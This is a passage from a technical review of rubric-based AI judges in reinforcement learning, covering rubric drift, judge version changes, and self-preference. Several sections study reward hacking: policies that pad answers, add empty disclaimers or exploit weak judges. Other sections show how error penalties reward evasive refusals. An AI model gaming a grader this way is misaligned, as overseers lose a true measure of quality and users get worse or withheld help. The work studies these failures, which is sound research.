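| Harmlessness, RMB dataset | 82.6 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | 69.8 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 65.0 |

Ordinary refinement did little damage in three of the four cases, and on the RMB dataset it helped. These figures probably overstate its risk, because for every method Ding and colleagues picked the final rubric by its low agreement on the target, which no ordinary developer would do. Each test also used only 1,000 pairs, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

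A fall of 28 points therefore seems to require something that selects for it, though not necessarily an attacker. A program that revises rubrics and keeps whichever version gives the policy the highest scores would select for rubrics that are easy to satisfy. Ding and colleagues did not test such a program.

#### Voting and extra benchmarks

Majority voting among three different models recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The true benefit may be even smaller, because the comparison is between three judges using the altered rubric and one using the original, and three judges using the original might have done better than one. All three judges follow the same misleading instructions, so they share many of their errors.

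Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark worked better in three of the four cases, but it did not reduce the largest drop, which was 27.9 points on the target. The rubric in that case also scored higher than the original on the second safety benchmark, 89.2% against 86.9%. Adding benchmarks helps only if one of them resembles the prompts the developer will use the rubric on.

#### From the rubric into the trained model

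Ding and colleagues then had the judge label 20,000 answer pairs from each domain, once with the original rubric and once with an altered one. They trained small models on each set of labels and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the results. On target prompts, the model trained under the altered rubric won 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness.

It also lost on benchmark prompts, winning 43.1% and 33.7% after training on benchmark data alone, even though the judge's agreement with people on the benchmark had not fallen. The agreement rate doesn't show which pairs a judge gets wrong. Suppose two rubrics each match the human choice on 70% of pairs. If the 30% that each gets wrong are different pairs, the rubrics contradict each other on 60% of pairs. They would get the same benchmark score, but the models trained with them would be quite different.

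Training can also exaggerate a rubric's tendency beyond what any answer in the benchmark shows. One altered rubric favoured short answers, and the policy trained on its verdicts gave one-token replies where a brief explanation would have been better. AI evaluators made these comparisons too, and DeepSeek-V3 had also rewritten the rubrics. However, separate reward models gave similar results on target prompts.

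### The same words under a different judge

Even if nobody edits the rubric, the judge may change. A developer may upgrade it, or may train it together with the policy, as in the self-rewarding systems. Shan and Shao propose a way to detect the effect. The developer sets aside a fixed collection of answers and has the judge score them on a criterion before training ($s_0$) and again after $t$ rounds ($s_t$). Then

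$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

If the judge still ranks the answers the same way, the correlation is close to 1 and the drift is close to 0. Shan and Shao note that the measure still needs testing.

Measuring drift by correlation misses a uniform shift in scores. Suppose the judge first scores four reference answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and later scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so measured drift is zero, although the judge has become one point more lenient. Comparing the averages, 2.5 and 3.5, shows the change.

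Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Raising every score by the same amount makes no difference under Gunjal and colleagues' method, which uses only relative scores. But if the developer trains only on answers that score at least 4, two of the four answers now qualify instead of one.

Such shifts in scoring level are common. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 models' grades correlated similarly with the human grades (0.47 to 0.56), but their average grades differed by up to 219 points. With the same rubric and essays, five changes from an older model to a newer one moved the average by 19 to 133 points.

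Sunkavalli had predicted that these changes would not affect a weighted form of kappa, a standard measure of agreement with people, but in four of the five cases they did. This measure is partly sensitive to the overall level of the scores, so a developer who tracked it would usually notice a change, but not whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient. Grading the same essays with both versions of the judge shows the direction and size of the change. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest needed about 100.

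Averages alone can also mislead. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score proposals for machine-learning research. The newer Gemma was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving a small average shift that could have been due to chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. If a judge gives every answer the same score, the correlation is undefined.

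According to Zhang and Yang, a developer can adjust the scale if only the level of the scores has moved, but has to rescore everything or keep the old judge if their order has changed. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the new judge is unusable for that task.

They also measured how much a judge disagrees with itself. For most models, two runs of the same version gave rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.82. The correlation between the two versions was 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma. A correlation below 1 alone therefore doesn't show drift. The developer needs to score the reference answers twice at the start to learn how much variation is normal.

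### How differently models read one constitution

A new judge may also interpret a principle differently from the old one. The best evidence comes from studies that give several models the same constitution. These studies compare models at a single point in time, so they are only indirect evidence of drift, but they suggest how much a rule's meaning could change when a developer replaces the judge.

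In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned principles from Claude's constitution into 56 rules. Five open models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. A rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" split the judges more than 85% of the time. Judges can easily disagree about this rule because it's unclear whether, for example, a good recipe for lentil soup expresses such a desire.

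Stronger models also disagree when they apply the same written rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, and had them judge whether answers complied. Any two of the three agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement arose because they interpreted the principles differently. The answers were to unusually difficult requests, which the researchers had designed to bring two values into conflict.

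Some of this disagreement is random. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* by having models apply the same principles repeatedly. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. A single model agreed with its own earlier verdict 80.5% of the time. Most of the disagreement between models would therefore have occurred even with a single model, and differences in how the models read the principles added about eight points.

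Judges agree more closely when criteria are concrete. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark graded by five judges, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.92 with each other and differed mainly in how high each judge scored overall. Agreement was highest for quantitative reasoning, where a judge can check the answer, and lower for more subjective requirements. Changing the judge would probably change verdicts more under a constitution of broad principles than under a rubric with concrete criteria, such as whether an answer mentions bleeding.

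#### When the neighbouring rules change the reading

The same model can also apply a rule differently depending on the rules around it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge assessed 500 conversations against each rule on its own and against the whole list. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the rate of reported violations changed by more than chance would explain. The judge was almost always more lenient when it had the whole list.

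In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all the rules. The presence of other rules also weakened rules that OpenAI ranks among its most important, such as the one that requires a model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. A developer who adds twenty harmless style rules might therefore loosen a safety rule without changing its text.

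Liao and colleagues also report that a judge's overall verdict conflicts with its separate verdicts more often as the list of rules grows, from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of this increase may occur because more separate verdicts create more chances for error. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 2% of the time for each separate rule, and these errors were independent, 57 rules would produce at least one false report in 68% of conversations. The comparison of individual rules doesn't have this problem, but without agreed correct verdicts, it can't show whether the judge is too lenient with the full list or too strict with a single rule.

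Instructions on how to interpret a rule can reduce disagreement between judges. He et al. borrowed methods from law, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. For the five most disputed rules, telling every judge to use the same method generally reduced disagreement, though some methods worked for one rule and not for another. A developer who states the method can also keep it the same when the judge changes.

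### The same judge, but different answers

A rule can stop serving its purpose even when neither the text nor the judge changes. Suppose 100 answers pass the bleeding item early in training, and 90 explain the risk. Later, another 100 pass, but only 40 explain it, and the rest contain the stock sentence. The judge would have accepted that sentence from the start, but the policy rarely wrote it at first. Shan and Shao describe a similar trick in which a model repeats the rubric's terms, for example by writing "I have ensured safety", without meeting its requirements.

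Shan and Shao count new ways of passing as a cause of drift, along with the general change in answers as a policy improves. Their formula can't detect either one if the judge is fixed, because the same judge would be scoring the same old answers. Apart from random variation, $s_t$ would equal $s_0$ and the drift would be zero. Someone has to examine what the policy writes now to detect a new way of passing. Shan and Shao suggest watching for a growing gap between rubric scores and human preferences.

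### Re-scoring a frozen set of answers

When criteria and answers change together, a rising score may mean that the answers have improved or that the criteria have become easier. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *ELMES+* when they built a system for testing how well models teach. In each round, a program writes sample questions and answers, and a judge scores them. The program then revises both its instructions for writing answers and the descriptions of the criteria.

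As a safeguard, the system freezes a small set of questions and answers after the first round and scores them again under the later criteria. The frozen answers stay the same, so a large shift in their scores suggests that the criteria have changed. Suppose the average score for new answers rises from 3.2 to 4.0, while the average for the frozen answers rises from 3.2 to 3.9. Most of the apparent progress would then come from easier grading.

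The frozen set is even more useful because the system's other safeguards could hide such a change. The program may rewrite a criterion's description and examples, but must keep its name and weight so that scores stay comparable. Two score reports can therefore list the same criteria with the same weights even though the descriptions of those criteria differ. The system also returns to an earlier version if a revision lowers the average score. This protects against some bad revisions but also favours lenient criteria, which raise the average.

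Re-scoring the frozen answers can show the effect of changing the judge as well as the wording, but if the developer changes both at once, it shows only their combined effect. The frozen answers also come from the first round, so they contain none of the tricks that a policy learns later.

### When a change is a correction

All these checks can mislead, because rules sometimes ought to change. People revise their criteria when they see new answers, as participants in Shankar and colleagues' study did, and a developer may replace an outdated rubric on purpose. A check that treats the first version as the standard will report every improvement to the rules as drift.

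In Zhang and Yang's results, the newer Gemma ranked many proposals differently from the older one, which a drift measure would flag. But it was also far better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. On a small test set, the average gap between the two groups grew from 1.0 to 3.9 standard deviations. Human reviewers had verified the flaws, so the comparison had a standard independent of both judges.

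Two of the changes that Sunkavalli studied show why such a standard is necessary. They were about the same size, but one moved the judge towards the human grades and the other moved it away from them.

| Change of judge | Average distance from human grades, before | After | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 148 points too low | 23 points too low | 0.47 to 0.50 |
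| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | 56 points too low | 189 points too low | 0.51 to 0.53 |

For this exam, the first change looks like a correction and the second like drift. Neither the size of the shift nor the correlation would have distinguished them, since the correlation rose slightly both times. The human grades came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they are a reasonable but imperfect reference.

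Sometimes a fact can settle whether a changed criterion is better than the original. Shan and Shao describe how a criterion in *EvoLM* changed from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to a statement that the answer is 144. The new criterion is better if 144 is correct, because a weak judge can apply it, but if 144 is wrong, the loop now rewards a mistake.

When no fact settles whether a rule change is a correction, the best evidence is the verdicts that changed. The developer can collect answers that get different verdicts under the old and new versions of the rule, then ask people to judge them without knowing which version gave which verdict. If people mostly side with the new version, the change is probably a correction. The answers should come from actual use, because the rubrics in Ding and colleagues' study did well on benchmarks and failed elsewhere. Agreement among AI judges can't replace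 human judgment here, because they can all apply a bad rule in the same way.

It also helps to write down in advance what a change should do. If a developer adds kidney disease to the warfarin rubric, answers that ignore it should lose points and the other scores should barely move. If long answers also start to lose points, the edit has had an unintended effect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing a constitution with human decisions on a varied set of cases, which would give later reviewers a record of what the constitution's principles were supposed to mean.

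Old decisions can go out of date too. If people rejudge the same cases and reach different verdicts, their standard may have changed, and a judge that changes with it isn't drifting. People also disagree about taste, so a single changed verdict proves little. One of Ding and colleagues' examples asks how a startup founder might describe an online marketing business at a party. The better answer by the human label offers several possible phrasings, while the better answer under the altered rubric gives a single polished introduction. Either choice is defensible, but taste is much less likely to explain a loss of 27.9 points over 1,000 pairs.

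## How fixed rules can reward compliance without quality

A developer worried about drift can freeze the rubric's wording, the judge and the instructions for reading each rule. This gives training a stable target, but it also gives the policy time to find the easiest way to hit it. *Rigidity* means applying criteria literally, or keeping them fixed, when their purpose calls for something else. The term covers three separate faults.

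A judge may apply a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train its models, gives the example of a rule to "always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A judge that applied this rule literally would mark down any answer that didn't suggest a therapist, even if the user was only a little sad that a favourite series had ended and didn't need one.

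A checklist may also omit something important. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the capital of France whose rubric checks only the name of the city, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

Finally, a list may stop separating good answers from better ones, because a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on the comparison. GRPO, the training algorithm in the experiments below, makes this worse because it rescales the differences that remain. For each answer $i$ it computes

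$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for all 16 answers to the prompt. Suppose every answer meets the whole rubric except one trivial item about bullet points, worth 1% of the total. Eight answers score 1.00 and eight score 0.99, so $\sigma$ is 0.005 and the rescaled values are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the item were worth half the rubric. The update therefore pushes towards bullet points as hard as it would have pushed towards a correct diagnosis.

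### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to separate the errors of a judge from the faults of a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that Gunjal and colleagues had used, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own fixed rubric. The reward for an answer is

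$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

$g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if it doesn't. A criterion with a positive weight describes something the answer should have. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and the answer earns those points by avoiding it. Every weight in the rubrics for these experiments was positive, so the formula reduces to the one in the warfarin example. A few criteria concerned faults but were worded positively, such as one requiring that the answer contain no incorrect statements.

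The researchers ran the training four times, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in both medicine and science. They compared the judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Most of the weak judge's mistakes gave undeserved credit. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts wrongly gave credit and 4.4% wrongly withheld it.

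The panel did not influence training. It regraded the policy's answers every 25 steps, and Mahmoud and colleagues used these grades to calculate an *exploitation rate*. They took the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. If answers gained 100 points of new credit and all three models rejected 40 of those points, the rate would be 40%.

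With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medicine with the weak judge showed a similar rise to the small one.

Part of that climb could happen without the policy learning to exploit the judge. A judge that makes random errors will credit some unmet criteria at every checkpoint, and as real improvement slows, those errors make up a larger share of the new credit. But quality did fall slightly on other measures. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained under the weak judge rose from 24.6% to about 37.9% and then slipped to 36.0%, while the weak judge's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, the same policy went from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 steps, then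 fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement with several parts. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related but different point. For example, a judge might accept "be careful when combining medicines" as a warning about bleeding. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge makes fewer mistakes of each kind without eliminating any kind.

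Since it costs a lot to run three frontier models on every criterion, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. At each checkpoint the policy writes answers with the rubric in view. They then compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability, per word fragment, that the policy gives an answer $y$, $x$ is the question and $C$ is the rubric. The value is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes with the rubric in view. In every run it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. A developer can't use it to find a criterion missing from the rubric, because the policy writes the comparison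 answers to the same rubric.

### A strong judge still prefers the worse answer

To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge with those of the base model it was trained from. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both comparisons produced a winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the base model without it.

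The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Over the course of training the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

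This is strong evidence that rubric scores no longer matched overall quality, but the size of the gap depends on how the researchers instructed the judges. They told the judges without a rubric to consider the qualities in the table, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That comparison closely resembles the difference between the two models, so more neutral instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the base model. All of these preferences also come from AI judges, and no doctors compared the answers.

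A count of individual claims gives this some support. Answers that met more of the criteria calling for particular content contained more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria an answer met. The longer answers probably contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. The additional true claims still don't help a patient who acts on a false one.

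Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one also reduced the loss in overall quality by more than half in both fields. The loss fell from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The rubric is the most likely source of the remaining loss.

### Why checklists favour longer answers

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the problem is what most criteria check. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that check whether something is present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria about what should be absent, and less than half of that share required the judge to verify that statements were true.

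During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but judges without the rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before. The policy had learned to add sentences that met the rubric's criteria without making its advice safer.

The imbalance is hard to avoid because nobody can list every mistake in advance. In an invented example, a small checklist gives one point for each item, and a patient again asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. A short answer warns about bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist. A longer one adds signs of bleeding, recommends ice for the knee, and claims that taking ibuprofen with food removes the bleeding risk, which is false and dangerous.

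| Criterion | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of the bleeding risk | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 1 | 1 |
| Lists signs of bleeding | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests a treatment without drugs | 0 | 1 |
| Makes no false medical statement | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 3 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |

The long answer wins even though the judge applied every item correctly and the checklist includes a test for false statements.

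### Penalties for errors, and the reward for refusing

One remedy is to give the last item, the check for false statements, more weight. If its weight is $w$, the short answer scores $(2+w)/(4+w)$ and the long one $4/(4+w)$, so the short answer wins only if $w$ is greater than 2, which is more than a third of the total weight. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, such checks had 3.6% of the weight. If the judge notices only half of all false statements, $w$ has to exceed 4, which is more than half of the total weight.

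Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing rubrics with more criteria about faults, but they did not train a policy on such rubrics. They repeated their comparison on HealthBench, where criteria about faults carry 22.5% of the weight, and found that overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance. However, it is weak evidence that criteria about faults help, because the policy had trained on the original rubrics in both cases and the judges who gave these ratings saw no rubric. The smaller loss must come from something else, probably the questions.

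Penalties also make it pay to say less. Suppose the policy refuses to discuss medicines and tells the patient to ask a pharmacist. The refusal makes no false statement and meets the second criterion, so it scores $(1+w)/(4+w)$. A full answer meets the first four criteria but has some probability $p$ of containing a false statement. Its expected score is

$$\frac{4 + w(1-p)}{4+w}$$

Refusing is the better strategy whenever $wp$ is greater than 3, where $p$ is the policy's risk of error. That never happens at $w = 3$, but at $w = 10$ it happens on every question where the risk is above 30%. Those will tend to be the hard questions, where a patient may need the most help.

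When a scoring rule gives credit for avoiding faults, an answer can earn many points that way alone. On HealthBench, the base model scored 21.2% under the original scoring, but the same answers scored 47.4% when Mahmoud and colleagues gave credit for each fault avoided. The extra credit does no harm as long as every answer to a prompt gets the same amount, but it rewards a policy for refusing if its full answers often contain faults.

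Graders have rewarded too much caution in practice. Bai and colleagues attributed their older assistant's habitual refusals to human raters' preference for evasive answers, and one of Ding and colleagues' altered rubrics led a judge to prefer a bare denial to an explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues did not report refusal rates, but their policies mostly erred by writing too much. The same kind of loop can thus produce too much caution or too much text, depending on the relative weight given to content and errors.

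Askell and Carlsmith reject help that is "watered-down" or "refuse-if-in-doubt". A rubric can partly reflect this by giving more weight to what the patient most needs to know. If the bleeding warning were worth 5 points instead of 1, then with $w = 10$ refusing would score higher only when the risk of error was above 70%. But the right balance differs from one question to the next, and a fixed rubric sets it in advance.

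### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the rubric as written but change which criteria count. At each training step, a random selection of criteria drops out of the reward:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the judge's mark for criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if that criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The method keeps the same criteria for all answers to a prompt, since otherwise an answer could score higher just because its criteria were easier. The judge still marks every criterion, and the method adds no calls to it.

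Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest, as an intuition and not an established explanation, that a trick aimed at one criterion gives no advantage when that criterion is dropped, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its advantage. Suppose one answer leads by one point on a single criterion and another leads by a tenth of a point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the average lead is the same, but the variance is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.025 for the second. The training signal in favour of the trick is therefore much noisier.

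The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to check answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the largest model's score on a hard part of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined when Sonnet was the judge, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. By then, GPT-4o-mini was giving the model about 98% of the available credit on the training questions, so the rubric barely distinguished one answer from another, but training continued.

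Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average late-training score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Some of the largest gains were on criteria that required real content, such as requested comparisons, where the share the stronger judge accepted rose from 41.9% to 55.9%. When no criteria were dropped, every science answer late in training ran to the length limit.

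Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were about equally high, so a developer who could stop at the peak would gain little from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each condition had only one run.

Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement in three ways, dropping half the items at random removes all three only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and keeping or dropping each group as a whole, which worked better at every model size.

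Dropout only selects from criteria already in the rubric, so it would not have added kidney disease to the warfarin rubric. The tests can't show whether answers improved in ways that rubrics don't measure, because the stronger judge also graded by rubrics.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues try to find missing criteria before training begins. Much as in *Rubricon*, models write answers that get full marks despite a serious defect, then revise the rubric until those answers lose marks. After up to seven rounds of revision, judges using the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. The procedure catches only defects that these models recognise. The rubric is also fixed once training starts, so the policy may find a way to gain marks that the models writing the flawed answers never tried.

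### Renewing the criteria

The alternative to fixed criteria is to replace them as the system changes. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They left the underlying model unchanged and revised its *harness*, the surrounding program that supplies instructions, tools and memory. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about training, but they compare fixed and changing criteria under otherwise similar conditions.

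In each round the agent attempts a set of tasks, and a model turns recurring failures into new criteria. A judge checks a record of the agent's actions against every criterion, without knowing whether the agent succeeded. The system ranks the criteria, partly by how well they distinguish failed attempts from successful ones, and uses the top ten to guide the next revision of the harness. A criterion becomes dormant when the failure it describes stops occurring, and can be reactivated if the failure recurs.

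The table gives the percentage of new tasks that the agent solved after several rounds of revision.

| Kind of task | No rubric | Fixed rubric | Renewed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 23.1 | 29.2 | 30.8 |
| Knowledge work | 44.0 | 34.0 | 52.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.8 | 55.6 | 63.9 |
| Writing code | 65.1 | 57.0 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.8 | 44.4 | 53.7 |

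Chen, Yan and colleagues conclude that a fixed rubric can be worse than none. The fixed rubric did score lower on average, but it did better than no rubric on three of the five kinds of task and lost mainly on knowledge work and code. The evidence for renewing the rubric is stronger, since the renewed rubric came first on all five. The agent averaged 44.2% on new tasks without any revision of the harness, and several rounds of work with a fixed rubric barely improved on that.

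Renewing the criteria makes them less rigid but also allows them to drift. In this experiment, the top ten criteria soon had little in common with the first ten, yet the agent was solving more tasks. Chen, Yan and colleagues could tell improvement from drift because the goal stayed fixed. The benchmark determined whether the agent had succeeded, and the system adopted a revision only if it clearly raised the success rate on a separate set of tasks.

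An answer to a health question usually has no such test. If a judge's verdict defined success, the system would favour criteria that predicted the verdict, including the judge's mistakes. For example, if the judge gave longer answers higher scores, criteria that reward extra detail would appear to distinguish success from failure very well, and renewal would keep adding them. A developer who renews criteria for open-ended questions therefore needs some other fixed standard, such as a set of human verdicts that the system can't change.

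### Rules or judgment

Developers face a similar choice when they write general principles for a model. Askell and Carlsmith describe the options as giving the model clear rules or cultivating good values and judgment that it can apply in context. They generally prefer the second, arguing that rules can't anticipate every situation and lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them in cases where they don't serve their goal.

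Askell and Carlsmith's second argument is that even narrow training can affect a model's broader character. A model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't benefit the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. If that is right, a rigid rule does harm well beyond the cases it covers. They call this their present understanding and illustrate it with a hypothetical case. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned to add disclaimers without giving safer advice, which fits the first half of the argument, but nobody tested whether its character had changed.

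Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has kept some hard constraints in its constitution, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. The legal scholar Yuval Shany finds that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that definitions, examples and ranked priorities give the model concrete help in applying them (article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

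OpenAI moved partly in the same direction on October 29, 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision dropped much of the detailed guidance on style but kept firm safety boundaries and an order of priority among instructions.

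In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec and concludes that they are similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines are the same, and the document still consists of principles and rules for action, whereas Anthropic's emphasises character. Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI treated the "love humanity" section as a matter of style when removing it.

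In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions "only literally", because they fail in cases people did not foresee, and against models that privately decide what a user really wants, because they replace the user's judgment with their own. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked, such as the likely consequences of an angry email, and leave the decision to the user.

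#### The case for firm rules

Askell and Carlsmith themselves note that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. Rules also make a model harder to manipulate. Someone who wants help with a weapon can argue that their case is different, and a model that weighs each case on its merits has to consider the argument. The constitution therefore asks Claude to keep to the hard constraints even if it has become convinced that ethics requires otherwise.

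Fixed rules have similar advantages when a model grades answers during training. An auditor can check whether a judge correctly applied a rule about naming a drug's main risk, but it is much harder to check whether the judge was right that an answer showed care. Judges also often interpret broad principles differently, so replacing a rigid rule with a broad value can bring back the drift that the rule prevented.

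Askell and Carlsmith think firm rules make the most sense where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. A rule against telling patients to stop taking warfarin on their own meets the first condition, but a rule that every answer must list signs of bleeding does not. The third condition applies to training in general, because training reinforces whatever persuades the judge. Giving the judge more discretion closes some loopholes in a checklist, but it also allows the policy to earn more reward by sounding convincing.

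## Judges that favour their own answers and share each other's errors

Good criteria still need a judge that applies them fairly. In self-rewarding systems, the judge grades its own answers, and in many others it belongs to the same model family as the policy. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own or related models' answers higher than their quality warrants. Developers can add other judges to counter it, but this works only to the extent that those judges make different mistakes.

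### Deserved and undeserved preference

Suppose a model compares its own answers with a weaker model's and prefers its own 80% of the time. If its answers are better 80% of the time, that may be good judgment. To find a bias, researchers need to know which answer is better without relying on the judge.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested judges on questions with verified answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference matched a real difference in quality. The judges still preferred some of their own wrong answers, particularly on tasks where they performed badly.

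Those votes are the ones that matter, and an overall figure can hide them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the overall bias as

$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-m)$$

where $a$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, $u$ is the average probability that it votes for itself when its answer is worse, and $m$ is the same probability when its answer is better. Take a judge with $a = 0.7$, $u = 0.42$ and $m = 0.82$. Both terms come to 0.126, so the overall bias is zero, although the judge gives its own worse answers a 42% chance of winning.

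But a high $u$ doesn't prove self-preference either. A model that got a question wrong probably lacks the knowledge to answer it, so its judgement may be a guess too. A judge that chose at random would pick its own wrong answers half the time, even with no preference for them.

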